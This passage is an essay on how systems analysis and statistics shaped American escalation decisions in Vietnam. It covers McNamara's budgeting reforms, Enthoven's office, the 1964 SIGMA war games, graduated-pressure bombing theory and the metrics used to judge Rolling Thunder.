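# Systems Analysis and Quantitative Metrics in American Escalation Decisions in Vietnam

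## The war, the Pentagon and systems analysis

The Vietnam War set the Communist government of North Vietnam, and the insurgents it backed in the South, against the government of South Vietnam and its main ally, the United States. The American presence grew from fewer than a thousand military advisers at the start of 1961 to more than half a million troops in 1968. For most of that time Robert McNamara was Secretary of Defense. His civilian staff had become known for systems analysis, which compares alternative ways to reach a stated goal by their costs and measured effects, with the assumptions written down. McNamara and his commanders also used statistics to follow the war, and Vietnam has since become the standard example of a war managed by statistics. How much the decisions to escalate depended on numbers is disputed.

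### A war without a front line

France, the former colonial power, gave up its war in Vietnam in 1954, and a conference in Geneva divided the country near the 17th parallel. Ho Chi Minh's Communists governed the North from Hanoi. An anti-Communist government in Saigon ruled the South with American money and advisers. Southern insurgents, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, took up arms against Saigon with Hanoi's support, and by 1965 units of the North Vietnamese Army were fighting beside them. American documents refer to the two together as VC/NVA.

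The United States wanted South Vietnam to stay non-Communist. The reporter Neil Sheehan, summarising the Pentagon Papers (the secret history of the war that McNamara commissioned), described a growing commitment to that goal and a readiness to fight the North to protect the South. The goal did not require conquering territory. President Lyndon Johnson ruled out invading the North, partly for fear that China would intervene as it had in Korea, and the Saigon government already claimed every province in the South. American battalions would sweep a district, fight if the enemy chose to stand, and move on. The Viet Cong would then return, or emerge from villages they had never left.

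The war in Vietnam had no front line that officers could follow on a map, as they had followed the Allied advance across France in 1944, so the Americans counted things like bombing flights, enemy dead and hamlets under government control. They used these counts as proxies for what nobody could observe directly, such as Hanoi's willingness to keep fighting or a village's loyalty.

### McNamara's budget

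McNamara had relied on figures to manage throughout his career. He taught at Harvard's business school and analysed the efficiency of American bombers for General Curtis LeMay during the Second World War, according to the Wilson Center's *McNamara, Robert S*. Ford hired him in 1946 as manager of planning and financial analysis and made him its president on 9 November 1960, the day after John F. Kennedy won the presidential election. Less than five weeks later, McNamara agreed to join the cabinet. The Department of Defense's official biography, *Robert S. McNamara*, describes him as "not especially knowledgeable about defense matters" at the time.

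A 1958 law had increased the defense secretary's authority over the armed services, and McNamara used that authority more forcefully than any secretary before him. According to *Civilian Control*, a chapter of the McNamara study *"I Made Mistakes"*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the services and were the president's senior military advisers, now reported to him instead of directly to the president. He overruled them freely, sometimes when they were unanimous, and said afterwards that it "didn't bother me in the slightest".

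McNamara's main instrument was the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, developed by Charles Hitch, whom he made Comptroller, the Pentagon's chief budget officer. Hitch had run the economics division at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. Until then each service had budgeted one year at a time under headings such as personnel and procurement. A secretary could see what the Army would spend on pay but not what the country spent on deterring a nuclear attack, because the Air Force budgeted for the bombers and the Navy for the submarines.

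Hitch reorganized the defense budget by purpose. His staff defined the main military missions, grouped forces from all the services by mission, and projected costs five years ahead, so that a weapon's later costs were visible from the start. They then compared different mixes of forces for the same mission and put the results in a draft presidential memorandum, which set out the options and a recommendation for the president. McNamara sent the draft to the Chiefs and the services for comment. The final version became the decision, which fed into the next year's plan. The Department of Defense counts sixteen of these memoranda between 1961 and 1968, on subjects such as nuclear forces and NATO.

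Alain Enthoven, the economist who ran the analysis for Hitch, described the old gap between planning forces and budgeting for them in a December 1968 interview, the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). The Chiefs used to recommend forces without saying what they cost, while budget officials recommended sums without saying what forces they would buy. He said that in 1968 the Chiefs had agreed on forces priced at $110 billion, although the department's last request to Congress was close to $80 billion. He also remembered a 1961 Navy briefing on how many missile submarines to buy. The briefing worked back from targets to submarines without mentioning the Air Force, which then commanded most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons.

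### What Enthoven's office did

Enthoven was about thirty and on leave from RAND when Hitch recruited him. He became Deputy Comptroller for Systems Analysis in 1961 and a deputy assistant secretary in 1962. In July 1965, the month Johnson committed the United States to a ground war, the Senate confirmed him as Assistant Secretary of Defense, heading his own Office of Systems Analysis. The office reviewed the services' requests for divisions, aircraft and missiles. Enthoven thought its value lay more in its independence than in its technique, because every service had an interest in its own programmes and the secretary needed people who would also show him the case against buying more.

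A comparison with invented numbers shows how the method works. A commander has $10 million a month to cut enemy supplies coming down a jungle road. The enemy sends 1,000 trucks a month, each carrying 4 tons, for a total of 4,000 tons. Air strikes cost $20,000 a sortie (one flight by one aircraft), so the money buys 500 sorties. Half the sorties destroy a truck, but half of those trucks are returning empty. For the same money, ground patrols destroy 100 loaded trucks and frighten another 200 into turning back.

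| Invented figures, per month | Air strikes | Ground patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Trucks destroyed | 250 | 100 |
| Cost per truck destroyed | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Tons stopped | 500 | 1,200 |
| Cost per ton stopped | $20,000 | about $8,300 |
| Tons that still arrive | 3,500 | 2,800 |

An analyst who counts burnt trucks will recommend aircraft over patrols by a margin of two and a half to one, while one who counts tons will recommend patrols by nearly the same margin. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but both recommendations may be useless. If the enemy needs only 2,000 tons a month to keep fighting, the two programmes together still leave him 2,300, and the commander has spent $20 million without changing the war. If the enemy needs 3,000 tons, patrols alone are enough to hurt him. The right choice depends on how much the enemy needs, which the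 commander can only guess, whereas burnt trucks are the easiest thing to count.

Enthoven told the LBJ Presidential Library that when his staff were unsure of a quantity, they ran the calculation with a low figure, a high one and the most probable one. If the answer stayed the same, the quantity did not matter much. If it changed, the secretary of defense had to use his own judgment or hedge. Enthoven described analysis as the servant of judgment and said no calculation could supply a best answer. He also distinguished analysis from computing. In the early 1960s he had worked out the effectiveness of nuclear forces himself on a slide rule, and computers later took over the repetitive part.

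The choice of measure also decided real cases, including the Air Force's proposal for the B-70, a bomber that would fly higher and faster than the last one. In a 1980s interview for American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven said the analysts preferred the Polaris missile submarine because they asked how much of a force would survive a Soviet attack and still be able to strike back. Bombers crowded on a few airfields did badly on that test however well they flew. The analysts also plotted dollars spent against targets destroyed, and the curve flattened once the missiles had covered everything worth hitting. Extra money beyond that point bought almost nothing, which gave the analysts a way to answer "how much is enough?"

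The analysis of missile defence had a different flaw. The Army calculated how many American lives its proposed anti-missile system would save, using the official intelligence forecast of Soviet forces. That forecast assumed the United States would have no such system, and nobody had flagged this. When Enthoven's office and the Army reworked the calculation, they found that the disputes over technical detail mattered little compared with whether the Soviets would respond with more warheads and decoys, as they could well afford to. An enemy who adapts is hard to account for in a cost-effectiveness table, and the United States also faced such an enemy in Vietnam.

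Systems analysis had a mixed record in weapons procurement, the work it was designed for. McNamara insisted that the Air Force and the Navy share a single fighter, the TFX, to save money, but its price rose sharply and the Navy dropped out in 1968. That year Enthoven conceded that he had been too confident about cost estimates.

The Systems Analysis office had no formal charge to assess the war in Vietnam. Its staff worked on budgets and weapons. Enthoven said that he lived "several years in the future" and had never been close to the running of crises. He also said, with regret, that his kind of analysis was hardly used in military operations. He thought the office's title misleading and would have preferred one about evaluating force requirements. *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of *How Much Is Enough?*, the book he published with Smith in 1971, similarly described the office's basic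 mission as working out what forces and weapons the country needed in relation to their tasks and costs. The book's contents are consistent with this, since one of its nine chapters deals with managing defence in wartime. The LBJ Presidential Library's guide to Enthoven's papers (2025) lists Vietnam as one of eleven subjects.

Inside the Pentagon, another civilian office, International Security Affairs, known as the "little State Department", handled most Vietnam policy. Enthoven's staff became involved in the war through supply. In 1966 he was flying to Hawaii about once a month with Paul Ignatius, the assistant secretary for logistics, to check whether factories were making enough bombs. The planning system also tracked monthly troop deployments and supply consumption. Until 1968, budgets were based on the assumption that the war would end by June.

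In January 1967, the office's Southeast Asia staff began publishing a monthly report on the fighting. Thayer (1975) collected its articles in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. About 350 copies of each issue went to readers in Saigon, the White House and elsewhere. A notice on the first page said that the report was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the secretary's views, but some readers complained that such a wide circulation implied his approval. Thayer's staff invited rebuttals and printed them. In 1967, the office also sent McNamara memoranda opposing a large request for troops.

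### How information reached the president

Most of what Washington knew about the ground war came from reports that officers wrote after combat. General William Westmoreland, who led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, required the responsible commander to report after every significant operation. The reports varied a great deal. Systems analysts reviewed those on 77 operations from 1966, in which units had listed 9,458 enemy as killed or captured. The narratives explained how this happened for only 3,600 of them, according to Thayer's collection.

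MACV added up the reports and sent its totals through the Pacific command in Hawaii to the Joint Chiefs, who passed them with their advice to McNamara. He then took a single Defense Department position to the president. At each step the figures became tidier and their readers were further from the event. A second agency reading the figures did not necessarily have a second source for them. McNamara had created the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1961 to pull together the services' intelligence work, and it answered to him and to the Chiefs. In 1968 the agency and the Chiefs' operations staff produced a handbook on the war, the *Military Fact Book*. According to its preface, the statistics came primarily from MACV's commander.

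The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was outside this chain. It reported to the president and the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, and its analysts could reach conclusions without a general's approval. The State Department had its own intelligence bureau, which the National Security Archive's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* describes as a small-scale version of the CIA's analytic branch. Reinstein's *The Way a Drunk Uses a Lamp Post* (2018) explains that analysts at both had to infer the enemy's intentions from photographs and past behaviour, because American codebreakers could not read Hanoi's high-level messages from April 1962 onward and the CIA never recruited a well-placed spy there. Reinstein also argues that Kennedy and Johnson settled the big questions in small informal meetings, and that an official who brought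 unwelcome estimates could be left out of them.

### Five decisions

Between early 1965 and the spring of 1968, Johnson made five decisions that first expanded the war and then limited it. The troop numbers below are approximate and refer to Americans stationed in South Vietnam.

| Date | Decision | US troops at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February to March 1965 | Begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam | 23,000 to 29,000 |
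| July 1965 | Send enough battalions to fight a ground war | 75,000 to 80,000, with 125,000 announced |
| June 1966 | Bomb oil storage near Hanoi and Haiphong | 270,000 |
| July 1967 | Set a ceiling of 525,000 troops, fewer than Westmoreland wanted | 450,000 |
| March 1968 | Refuse most of a request for 206,000 more | 515,000 |

Officials at the time thought it would be hard to turn back after July 1965. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, the volume on the ground build-up, records that they saw the choice as winning or losing South Vietnam and expected a long conflict with more deployments. The number of American troops in South Vietnam kept rising after March 1968, to almost 535,000 that June, as units already promised arrived along with a small reinforcement.

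The published figures for American troop strength are among the more dependable numbers of the war. Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, judges them accurate for the forces they counted. They left out the crews on ships off the coast and the men at bases in Thailand, Okinawa and Guam, from which the United States flew much of the bombing.

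## Graduated pressure and the decision to bomb North Vietnam

Johnson's first big step into the war was a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam, Rolling Thunder, which ran from March 1965 to November 1968. Its designers hoped that Hanoi would choose to stop supporting the insurgency. *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* (Rosen, 1982) quotes their admission that the measures "would almost certainly not destroy" Hanoi's capacity to support it. Their method was graduated pressure, which means raising military force in steps, with pauses, so that an opponent gives way to avoid the next step.

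### Coercion by steps

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known theory of this kind of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the second book, which came out after the bombing had begun, he distinguished deterring from compelling. Deterring an opponent means stopping him from doing something he has not yet done, while compelling him means making him do something, such as call off a war. A deterrent threat can stand for years, and it has worked if nothing happens. Waiting does not compel an opponent, so the side making the threat usually has to start causing pain and keep it up until he complies. Complying is also more humiliating than being deterred, because everyone can see a government back down under bombing, whereas a government that never invades can say it never meant to.

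Washington was trying to compel Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South. This kind of campaign begins with a small attack that does little harm but shows that the attacker is willing to use force. The attacker spares the most valuable targets so that he can still threaten to destroy them. Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's planning council, complained to McNamara in November 1964 that officials were thinking too much about damage and too little about the signal. He wanted any force against the North to be "as limited and insanguinary as possible". The attacker then pauses so that the opponent can comply without openly obeying. William Bundy explained in his *Draft Paper by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* that one such pause would test whether Hanoi would reduce its support for the Viet Cong and negotiate. If the opponent does nothing, the attacker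 escalates.

The reasoning comes down to an inequality. Hanoi gives way when

C > V

where C is the cost it expects from further bombing if it fights on, and V is the value it puts on winning the South. C is roughly p × D: the probability, in Hanoi's eyes, that the Americans will carry on, multiplied by the harm they would do by destroying what is left. Damage already done does not count, because Hanoi cannot recover a burnt fuel depot by surrendering.

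Suppose the North's factories, ports and power stations are worth 100 units to Hanoi (D), and its leaders see a 60 percent chance (p) that the Americans will destroy them all. The expected loss, C, is then 60. If Hanoi values continuing the war (V) at 50, it should give way at once. If it hesitates, and the Americans destroy 40 units' worth without making Hanoi think further destruction is more likely, C drops to 36 and Hanoi has no reason to yield. If V is 150, Hanoi will fight on even when it is certain of losing everything. Each round of bombing destroys part of what the Americans are threatening, so to keep up the pressure it has to raise p enough to offset the fall in D.

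American analysts could estimate D, at least in American prices, by photographing and counting the targets. But they had so little intelligence from inside Hanoi's leadership that they had to guess at V and p. The Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* later concluded that the president's advisers had greatly underestimated Hanoi's commitment and overestimated what pressure would do to it.

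### Early estimates and the target list

Rostow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk early in 1964 that Hanoi might call off the war for fear of losing its new industry and having to depend on China. A government-wide group tested this idea that winter, according to Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. The group's intelligence officers thought the most the United States could expect was a temporary reduction in Hanoi's support. They also warned that failed bombing might do more harm than losing a smaller war, because the United States would have committed itself more deeply. Ford found no sign that Rostow passed any of this on to Rusk. Ford was one of the CIA's representatives in the Vietnam working groups, so he has a stake in showing that the agency's analysts were right, but he quotes the documents at length.

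In March 1964 McNamara recommended preparing to begin "Graduated Overt Military Pressure" at 30 days' notice, and Johnson agreed. Michael Forrestal of the White House staff drafted a political scenario to accompany the plan. In his *Memorandum From Michael V. Forrestal of the National Security Council Staff*, he warned that the scenario did "two major violences" to the thinking of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One was that it added an intermediate phase before direct American attacks, which some of the Chiefs wanted to begin immediately.

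The Joint Chiefs drew up a list of 94 targets in North Vietnam. McNamara asked them whether destroying all of them would make Hanoi stop supporting the Viet Cong and, if not, what would. The list identified what to bomb, but not how the bombing would affect Hanoi's decisions. Rosen, who criticizes McNamara harshly elsewhere, thinks he was right to ask.

Official intelligence sometimes contradicted the sceptics. An estimate of 9 October 1964 concluded that Hanoi would probably respond to gradually increasing air attack by suspending its military attacks in the South for a time and renewing the insurgency later. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, expecting Hanoi to step up the fighting. Within weeks, the Viet Cong made their most damaging raid so far on an American base.

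### The SIGMA war games

The Pentagon had meanwhile simulated the war twice. The Joint War Games Agency, which ran such exercises for the Joint Chiefs, held SIGMA I-64 from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* entry in the Hoover Institution's war-game archive, the game had three teams of about fifteen people and two moves. Blue played the United States and Red the Communist side. The third team, Control, ran the game by free adjudication, meaning that umpires used their own judgement, rather than dice or fixed tables, to decide the results of each side's orders.

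Most of the players were lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank, but some were more senior. In *War Games*, a letter to General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Richard Helms (1964) wrote that CIA director John McCone expected to join Taylor on a "Blue Senior Policy Team".

Blue escalated against the North. Red did not yield and sent many more troops into the South, where the already bad position of Blue's ally worsened. By the end Blue could only expand the war enormously, at the risk of bringing in China as in Korea, or start to withdraw and lose prestige. Ford, who played in the game, and another CIA officer told McCone in a critique that it was "highly dubious" that attacking the North would save the South, since the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South itself. They also thought the game had understated how badly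 Congress and the public would react.

SIGMA II-64, played in September, had more senior players, including General Earle Wheeler, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs; General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force; and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser and William's brother. Bombing again failed to bring victory closer, and the game ended in stalemate. The officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, ten days before Marines actually landed on 8 March. Robert Myers, who played for the CIA, concluded that even five American divisions would not materially change the situation.

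The war game reports reached cabinet officials but had almost no effect. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson. George Ball, the under secretary of state and the most senior opponent of bombing, asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Ford found no answer in the files. Schneider and Ganz also write that the games weakened McCone's faith in bombing, but that is hard to reconcile with Ford's account. McCone went to only one session of SIGMA II, and his assistant said he "hated all war games". Six weeks after SIGMA I, he urged that any attack on the North be a hard one.

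LeMay, Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games as biased. One complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara objected that they favoured human emotion over rational calculations of damage. The objections have some force, because the umpires decided what bombing would lead to. The results therefore reflected what well-informed Americans believed about Hanoi's resolve and did not measure it independently, but calculations of damage could not measure it either. The games did make senior officials consider what they would do in Hanoi's place. A Red team in an earlier SIGMA game, in 1962, said its aim "was to win even though it might take years", whereas Blue seemed to want only not to lose.

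### Three options

On 1 November 1964, two days before the presidential election, the Viet Cong mortared the American air base at Bien Hoa, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. Johnson decided not to retaliate, but he set up a working group under William Bundy to study what to do next. Its other members included Ford, Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin for the Joint Chiefs, and John McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor who ran the Pentagon's International Security Affairs office.

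The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises an October paper in William Bundy's files that set out five courses of action. Two of them kept military policy unchanged and sought a settlement, one by tolerating talks among the Vietnamese and the other by starting negotiations. By mid-November the working group had three options, which it kept revising until the end of the month.

| Option | First version | By the end of November |
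|---|---|---|
| A | Current operations, with reprisals for attacks | Also includes low-level attacks on the North |
| B, the "full squeeze" | Heavy, systematic bombing; talks only if bombing continues through them | Faster and less flexible, with talks in effect dropped |
| C, "progressive squeeze and talk" | Modest, gradual bombing that stops if Hanoi negotiates | Stronger bombing and tougher terms, much like the first version of B |

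Option C was the middle course, and the drawbacks of the other two made it attractive. The senior officials who met on 24 November rejected A because it promised only eventual defeat. The Joint Chiefs were the main supporters of B, along with the CIA, but it carried the greatest risk of a wider war. The State Department and McNamara's office preferred C. Their representatives, William Bundy and McNaughton, drafted the summary paper that their superiors discussed. McNaughton praised C for letting the United States decide at any time "to proceed or not, to escalate or not".

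Every option in the final set involved attacking the North. The Pentagon Papers describe two alternatives that the group considered early but never developed. One was to cap the number of Americans in the South and build a stronger position elsewhere, perhaps in Thailand. The other was to bomb briefly and conspicuously, blame Saigon for the failure, and negotiate a neutral South Vietnam. Mustin objected even to listing fallback positions, and the group played them down. The historians conclude that the process left Johnson without a real choice. They suspect that the White House was steering the group but could not document it.

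The intelligence officers attached to the group gave three reasons to doubt that bombing would work, each affecting a term of the inequality. First, Hanoi thought it was winning and expected American will to erode, so victory looked both valuable and likely. Second, most North Vietnamese lived in largely self-sufficient villages, so even the loss of the country's industry would not have a "crucial effect" on their daily lives. That made D smaller than one would infer from a list of factories. Third, Hanoi expected international opinion to force the Americans to stop, which lowered p.

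Mustin found the panel too negative. The group's final estimate gave more weight to the military effect of air strikes but remained pessimistic about how much damage Hanoi would accept before changing course. Ford, however, says that the report was submitted without any sign that the intelligence officers had dissented, and that Rusk, McNamara and Bundy did not mention these doubts to Johnson on 19 November. The CIA officers were not recommending that Johnson stay out. In his *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964), Ford told McCone that he and three colleagues agreed that South Vietnam would eventually collapse without new American action.

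On 1 December Johnson approved a compromise in two phases. The first, lasting about thirty days, added a few air strikes in Laos and promised reprisals for major attacks. The second was Option C's rising campaign against the North, which Johnson accepted only in principle and made conditional on reform in Saigon. The strikes in Laos were a weak signal. McNamara set them at two missions of four aircraft a week, and the North Vietnamese apparently did not notice until well into January that they were anything more than the Laotian air force's usual raids. When the Viet Cong bombed an American officers' billet in Saigon on Christmas Eve, Johnson ordered no reprisal. He told Taylor, now his ambassador in Saigon, that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air".

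### The February decision

By January even the plan's supporters expected it to do little for South Vietnam. William Bundy wrote that bombing offered "some faint hope" of improving matters in the South and would put the United States in a stronger position to defend Thailand. A McNaughton paper of 27 January defined the American objective as containing China, which did not necessarily require saving South Vietnam. McNaughton thought reprisals would not help the Saigon government much but would benefit American policy in the region.

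On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku, killing eight Americans and wounding 109. McGeorge Bundy, who was in South Vietnam, recommended immediate retaliation. He, McNaughton and two others had drafted a recommendation to bomb the North the day before the attack, and had expected to wait for a provocation that would justify it. Bundy believed the attack was a deliberate challenge, timed to coincide with the Soviet premier's visit to Hanoi. George Allen, a CIA analyst in Saigon, doubted this, partly because a captured attacker said his unit had rehearsed for a hundred days.

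Bundy flew home that day with two papers for the president. In the covering *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, he said defeat appeared inevitable within a year or so unless the United States did something new. He also dropped the condition Johnson had set in December, writing that the Saigon government "need be no stronger than it is today" for reprisals to begin.

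The annex, which Vassar College publishes as *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, set out a policy of "sustained reprisal". Bombing would rise and fall with the level of Viet Cong violence, so that Hanoi could always see both "the carrot of our desisting" and "a prospect of worse to come". The bombing was meant first to affect morale in the South, while changing Hanoi's mind was a "longer-range purpose". Bundy wrote that he could not accurately estimate the odds of changing the course of the war, but that they might be "somewhere between 25% and 75%".

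Bundy's range of 25 to 75 percent for the odds of success was so wide that it meant little more than that the policy might or might not work. The odds also did not affect his conclusion, because he added that the policy would be worth it even if it failed. He argued that the United States would at least escape the charge of not having done all it could, and would raise the risks of guerrilla warfare for others. Enthoven's analysts would have run the calculation at 25 percent and at 75, found the same answer both times, concluded that the odds did not matter, and then had to examine the other entries. Bundy listed the expected losses in aircraft and casualties, but he did not weigh the policy's benefits against the additional harm of failing after a deeper commitment, which the intelligence officers had warned about a year earlier. He came close when he wrote that America's power to deter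 would be "gravely weakened" by failure in Vietnam for any reason.

Johnson ordered reprisals for Pleiku. On 10 February the Viet Cong struck again, at Qui Nhon, and a White House meeting that afternoon discussed whether to retaliate, when, and against what. Over the next days single reprisals turned into a continuing programme. Bundy, in another *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1965), told Johnson on 16 February that those who favoured continuing action saw it as "a major watershed decision". He treated whether to order it and whether to declare it publicly as separate questions. The first Rolling Thunder strikes followed on 2 March.

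McNaughton was soon preparing for the signal to fail. His draft plan of 24 March began by assigning percentages to American aims: 70 percent for avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent for keeping the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 percent for giving the South Vietnamese a better and freer life. In the text reproduced by the City University of New York, he wrote that if Hanoi would not "play" the bargaining game he described, the United States must be ready to run greater risks in bombing, send more troops or settle for less.

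### The argument over gradual bombing

The Joint Chiefs had argued throughout for a sudden, heavy attack. After Bien Hoa they proposed sending B-52s by night against the Phuc Yen airfield outside Hanoi, followed at dawn by strikes on other airfields and on fuel storage around Hanoi and Haiphong. According to a CIA record, Wheeler told the president's senior advisers later that month that the Chiefs felt strongly "as a body" that enemy fighters and fuel had to be destroyed before any longer programme began. The Chiefs argued that a weak response would look like a lack of will, that a tit-for-tat policy would let Hanoi choose when the Americans attacked, and that affecting Hanoi's will required hitting its capabilities hard.

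Mustin went further and tried to remove Hanoi's will from the argument. He said the aim should be to cut the flow of support below the minimum the Viet Cong needed. If the bombing achieved that, V would be irrelevant. But nobody knew what that minimum was either, and the intelligence panel thought the insurgency could survive at a lower level on what it found in the South. The Chiefs' position was also less absolute than it sounds. On 18 November they recommended "a controlled program of systematically increased military pressures", which is close to the language of Option C.

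McCone was the strongest civilian advocate of a sudden blow. In early February he still wanted one raid a day, starting near the border and working north, but by 2 April he had changed his mind. He argued that bombing only bridges and supply lines would signal to Hanoi that fear of a wider war was limiting America's determination, and that the ground troops would end up "mired down in combat in the jungle". Johnson asked his friend Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer, to comment. Clifford replied that bombing on the scale McCone wanted would horrify the world and still guarantee nothing. If victory required it, he said, the United States should not escalate at all.

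A study reproduced in the U.S. Navy's *Bombing as Policy Tool Vietnam* found that the campaign did not break Hanoi's will. That does not show that the Chiefs were right. Ford points out that gradual escalation gave the North time to get used to bombing and build up its defences before the Americans hit hard, but he sees no guarantee that a heavy attack at the outset would have done much for the war in the South. Rosen criticizes gradualism, but he thinks the Chiefs' full campaign would not have ended the war on American terms either.

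Rosen objects to the theory itself, arguing that Schelling and the political scientist Robert Osgood had written about bargaining and called it a theory of war. Schelling said his theory was "not concerned with the efficient application of violence". Officials who thought this way asked what message an action would send and neglected its effect on the battlefield. They also treated ground troops as messages. In March 1965 McNaughton tried to replace the Marines bound for Da Nang with a lighter airborne brigade, apparently because heavy units would suggest that the Americans meant to stay. Later that month Taylor cabled Washington to ask what strategy the arriving troops were to follow. He got no answer, and within a month Johnson had authorised 82,000 men.

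Rosen also repeats Westmoreland's story that McNaughton laughed at a request to bomb unfinished anti-aircraft missile sites, calling them a Soviet gesture that Hanoi would never use. As Rosen notes, Westmoreland told the story secondhand and with some bitterness, so it is weaker evidence than the cables.

The documents show that officials used the language of signals from 1964 onwards, but not that the theory persuaded them to bomb. Rosen himself offers a simpler motive, that Johnson would not lose South Vietnam but would not yet send the 208,000 troops McNamara had once estimated a ground war would need, and signals required much less. The Pentagon Papers historians likewise suspect that officials had run out of other ideas and that bombing would "make it look like we tried". If so, limited-war theory mattered mainly as a respectable way to describe the decision, and less as a cause of it.

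The best defence of graduated pressure is that it limited the risk of provoking China and the Soviet Union. Johnson's fear of Chinese intervention, which kept him from invading the North, also made him cautious about bombing it. He later told his biographer Doris Kearns that if China threatened to retaliate against slow escalation, "we'd have plenty of time to ease off the bombing". A surprise attack on Hanoi's airfields would not have given him that time. William Bundy took the danger seriously enough to ask two members of his group privately whether an extreme Communist response might force the United States to choose between defeat and using tactical nuclear weapons.

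Official estimates put the risk lower. The working group saw very little likelihood that either power would intervene, and the intelligence estimate *Probable Consequences of Certain US Actions with Respect to Vietnam and Laos* (1964) predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid military action in the area. Ball thought the risk remained even if the United States moved slowly. In his 1966 *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he wrote that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China. He was wrong about the campaign Johnson fought, since China never entered the war as it had in Korea, but nobody can know how China would have responded to the campaign the Chiefs wanted.

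Restraint also weakened the threat. McNaughton thought it important that Moscow and Beijing understand that American action was limited, and McGeorge Bundy wanted to make clear to the whole world that the United States was not trying to destroy or conquer North Vietnam. Hanoi heard the same assurances, from which its leaders could tell roughly how much they stood to lose.

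## How the Rolling Thunder bombing was measured

American staffs measured the effort behind Rolling Thunder, the damage it did and its effect on the war in the South. For effort, they counted sorties, tons of bombs, aircraft lost and dollars spent. For damage, they tracked how many targets on the Joint Chiefs' list pilots had hit, what share of the North's oil storage and electricity capacity they had destroyed, and what repairs would cost. The effect on the South mattered most, but nobody could observe it directly. To estimate it, an analyst had to know how many men and supplies came down jungle trails at night and how many would have come without the bombing.

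The Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam* took most of the figures below for 1965 and 1966 from a CIA study of January 1967. The count of attack sorties for 1965 comes from the CIA's *Rolling Thunder* (1967) and excludes escort, reconnaissance and other supporting flights. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Type | Measure | 1965, from March | 1966 | 1967, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
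| Effort | All sorties | 55,000 | 148,000 | – |
| Effort | Attack sorties | 25,880 | 82,200 | 75,500 |
| Effort | Tons of bombs | 33,000 | 128,000 | 147,000 |
| Effort | Aircraft lost | 171 | 318 | about 230 |
| Effort | Combat losses per 1,000 attack sorties | 6.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Effort | Direct cost | $460 million | $1,247 million | – |
| Damage | Listed targets struck since the start | 158 | 185 of 242 | – |
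| Damage | Economic and military damage | $70 million | $130 million | – |
| Effort and damage | Cost of one dollar's damage | $6.60 | $9.60 | – |

The table has no row for the bombing's effect on the South because nobody had a dependable yearly figure. The closest was McNamara's mid-1966 statement that daily supplies on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos, were up 150 percent from 1965.

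An officer could find progress in the table, since the enemy shot down less than half as many aircraft per sortie in 1966 as in 1965, but a critic could point out that the American cost per dollar of damage rose by almost half. The CIA calculated this ratio by dividing direct American spending on the raids (lost aircraft, sortie overheads and munitions) by what North Vietnam would have to spend on repairs. The CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* cautioned against treating the ratio as a measure of total effectiveness.

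The bombing did $130 million in damage, roughly 8 percent of North Vietnam's annual output, while the raids cost the United States a small fraction of 1 percent of its own. A rich country might have accepted that ratio of cost to damage. But the North's allies sent it about $730 million in military and economic aid in 1966, more than five times the damage. The direct cost of the raids also understated the full cost. According to an article in Thayer's collection, Systems Analysis calculated in December 1967 that stopping the bombing would save about $2.2 billion in 1968, counting pay, pilot training, air bases and a carrier. That was about 9 percent of the cost of the war.

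The number of listed targets struck depended on which targets the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose to list. The list had grown from 94 targets to 242, and *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, noted that the Chiefs had lowered their standards to lengthen it. The list began with eight industrial sites and had 24 by the end of 1965, 18 of them power plants. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who ran the campaign from Pacific Command in Hawaii, complained that only 1 percent of some 81,000 sorties had gone against listed targets.

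The CIA estimated casualties in the North at 13,000 in 1965 and 23,000 to 24,000 in 1966, about 80 percent of them civilians. A government review in 1969 estimated that American air strikes had killed about 52,000 civilians there.

### Counting trucks

Most sorties targeted the transport system. Many were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled a road, railway or waterway and attacked whatever they found moving. Systems Analysis tried to measure the efficiency of these patrols as the number of vehicles, boats and railway wagons destroyed or damaged per sortie. In January 1967 its staff reported that efficiency was falling. They then switched to a file with a narrower definition of armed reconnaissance, and efficiency appeared to be rising fast, from 142 targets per 1,000 sorties in late 1965 to 619 in the spring of 1967. In July they suggested that the enemy's losses might soon become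 very significant.

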